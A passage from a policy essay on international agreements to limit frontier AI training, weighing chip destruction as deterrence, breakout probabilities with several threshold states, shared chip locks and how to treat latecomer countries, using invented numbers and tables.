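Intermediate risks are the difficult case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breakout might cause a catastrophe that does 100 units of harm, and that destroying both countries' chips does 30. If destruction would certainly stop the breakout, a government should act once it puts the risk of catastrophe above 30 percent. If the cheater has probably copied its weights elsewhere, so that destruction works only half the time, the risk has to exceed 60 percent. And if the economy depends on AI so heavily that destruction does 60 units of harm, a half chance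 of stopping the breakout doesn't justify it even when catastrophe is otherwise certain. Plan A makes the economy more dependent on chips each year, so the threat to destroy them is likely to become less believable.

Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He describes a new American president who believes that superintelligence has become safe and goes ahead, while other governments are unconvinced but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so they let it happen and hope for the best. He still thinks this is far better than the present, because the world would have had several more years to study the dangers and criticize the safety arguments. That is a good defense of Plan A as a whole, but it implies that compute destruction would probably not stop a dangerous breakout that looked fairly safe.

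To remove the hesitation, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before anyone checked it.

The planners are open to a version with fewer chips. In a list of research suggestions titled *Plan A*, a member of the team writes that limiting compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative very reasonable but prefers his own, because governments can at least try to destroy chips, while nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also values the extra chips because, as Davidson concedes, they leave room for safer but less efficient methods.

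### Adding more powers

When more countries catch up with the leaders, rivals become more alike, which shortens the response window in Gan's model. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, because it relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring a follower that needs 12 months (12 ÷ 4.4). At the standard price, the two countries would never sign an agreement. At half the price they could, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

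If two countries are also equal in capability, the one that cheats is ahead immediately, so the agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. The agreement holds until month 12.4 if a cheater needs to make as much progress as a full-speed program makes in its first 12 months, but it never holds if six months' worth is enough. Plan A would bring China close to equal capability.

The risk also grows with the number of threshold states. If each has a 2 percent chance of breaking out in any year, independently of the others, the chance that none of n states breaks out in ten years is 0.98^(10n). For two states that is about 67 percent, so the chance of at least one breakout is about 33 percent. For ten states it is about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one breakout rises to about 87 percent. The last column of the table assumes that other governments detect and stop two thirds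 of the attempts.

| Threshold states | Chance of at least one breakout in ten years | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 percent | 6 percent |
| 2 | 33 percent | 13 percent |
| 5 | 64 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 | 87 percent | 49 percent |

For ten states to be no riskier than two, each state's yearly chance of breaking out would have to be about five times lower, at about 0.4 percent. If enforcement stops two thirds of attempts, five states are slightly safer than two states with no enforcement.

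The chances would not be independent, because many breakouts would have a common cause, such as the collapse of the agreement, a war between its members, or a discovery that made forbidden training cheap. In an extreme case, the agreement has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, and all ten states break out together if it collapses but none does otherwise. Each state is as likely to break out as before, but the chance of at least one breakout in ten years falls from 87 to 18 percent. The outcome of a breakout is much worse, though, because all ten states race at once.

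One state's decision can also change how likely the others are to break out, as in a chain of proliferation. The more neighbors a government has at the threshold, the more often it will suspect that one of them is about to break out, so each state might be more likely to break out in a group of ten than in a group of two. But a larger group could also make its members safer. More governments would be reading the records and more could catch up with a cheater, so each might expect to gain less by cheating. If the first breakout were punished quickly and visibly, the remaining states might also become more cautious.

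The safer outcome depends on somebody punishing the first cheater, and with three powers it is less clear who would. If the United States broke the deal, China and Europe might both want its data centers destroyed, but each would prefer that the other attack them, because the attacker would expose its own data centers to retaliation. Restarting development is also ambiguous, because if China resumes training after detecting an American breakout, Europe may see only that China has resumed training.

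Forethought points out that deciding where a third power should put its data centers is also hard. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its sites would presumably be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China, its main rival, to destroy the rest. If China and Europe cooperated, they could start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

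Locks on chips would have a similar problem. Suppose there are ten powers, and each one's chips need permission from all nine others to run. Any one rival could stop a breakout, but it could also shut down a country's economy over an unrelated quarrel. If each of the nine has a 1 percent chance of doing this in a given year, the country faces about a 9 percent chance that at least one of them will. If five of the nine had to agree before the chips stopped, one hostile government could not stop them alone, but a cheater could keep its chips running if five allies refused to act.

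Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who gets this power. He would give it to the major powers, because they might not join otherwise, but not to North Korea. Countries that hosted other people's data centers would have some of it automatically, since they could send in their own troops. One critic of the AI Futures Project's proposed deal complains that it has no procedure for making decisions. Two governments may be able to manage without one by settling matters between themselves, but that would be much harder for ten.

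### Admitting latecomers or keeping them out

These problems are a reason to keep the number of threshold states small. A cap could do this by letting the United States and China train at the limit and preventing everyone else from reaching it. But the excluded countries may refuse to join an agreement that keeps them permanently behind, and then nobody would have the right to inspect them.

The NPT had this difficulty because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked all others to forgo them. India called this discriminatory and never signed. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and all three built weapons. Even France and China, which the treaty recognized as nuclear powers, didn't join until 1992. Most countries accepted the unequal terms, but those that refused included several with the strongest reasons to want a bomb.

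A cap might exclude some countries whose cooperation it would need. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes Plan A for assuming that other countries would join easily. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and considerable leverage, much of it from their place in the chip supply chain. Friedman expects them to bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. The United States and China can't control the supply of new chips without their help, so these countries could probably demand a place at the frontier. A country without chip factories or a large market would have much less to bargain with.

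Poor terms can also make cheating more attractive. In Gan's main example, each country would get half of the control over the future if they raced. If the leader would get 60 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last workable date for the agreement moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. Gan didn't model small countries, but by the same reasoning, those with the least to gain from an agreement would probably be the hardest to deter. Giving latecomers a larger share of the benefits would therefore reduce the risk, as long as that share didn't include chips they could use for a breakout.

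A bargain like the one the United Arab Emirates made over reactor fuel would let a country join without becoming a threshold state. The country would accept inspections and use models trained elsewhere, and most of the chips serving it would stay abroad. The table compares this bargain with the two simpler policies for eight latecomers. It assumes that the United States and China each have a 2 percent chance of breaking out per year. All the probabilities are invented.

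| Policy towards the eight latecomers | Yearly chance of breakout | Chance of at least one breakout in ten years, including the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Let all eight train at the cap on their own chips | 1 percent each | 70 percent |
| Exclude all eight, and two start programs of their own | 5 percent for each of the two | 76 percent |
| Inspect all eight, but keep most of their chips abroad | 0.2 percent each | 43 percent |

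Exclusion is the worst policy in this example even though six of the eight countries do nothing. If none of the eight started a program, it would be the best, at 33 percent. The choice between exclusion and full admission therefore depends mostly on whether a few determined countries could get enough chips without the agreement's members. That would now be very hard for anyone except China, so exclusion could work for some years. It would become riskier as more countries learned to make chips and as training methods improved. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement costs rise as more actors become able to break an agreement, so its members would pay more to contain outsiders as the danger from them grew.

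Inspection with few local chips looks best in the table, but the countries most willing to accept it are probably those that would never have broken out. A government that wanted the option of a breakout would insist on having chips on its own territory, as Iran insisted on having its own centrifuges. The members would then have to decide whether to give that country the chips and inspect it closely, or leave it outside the agreement and try to cut off its chip supply.
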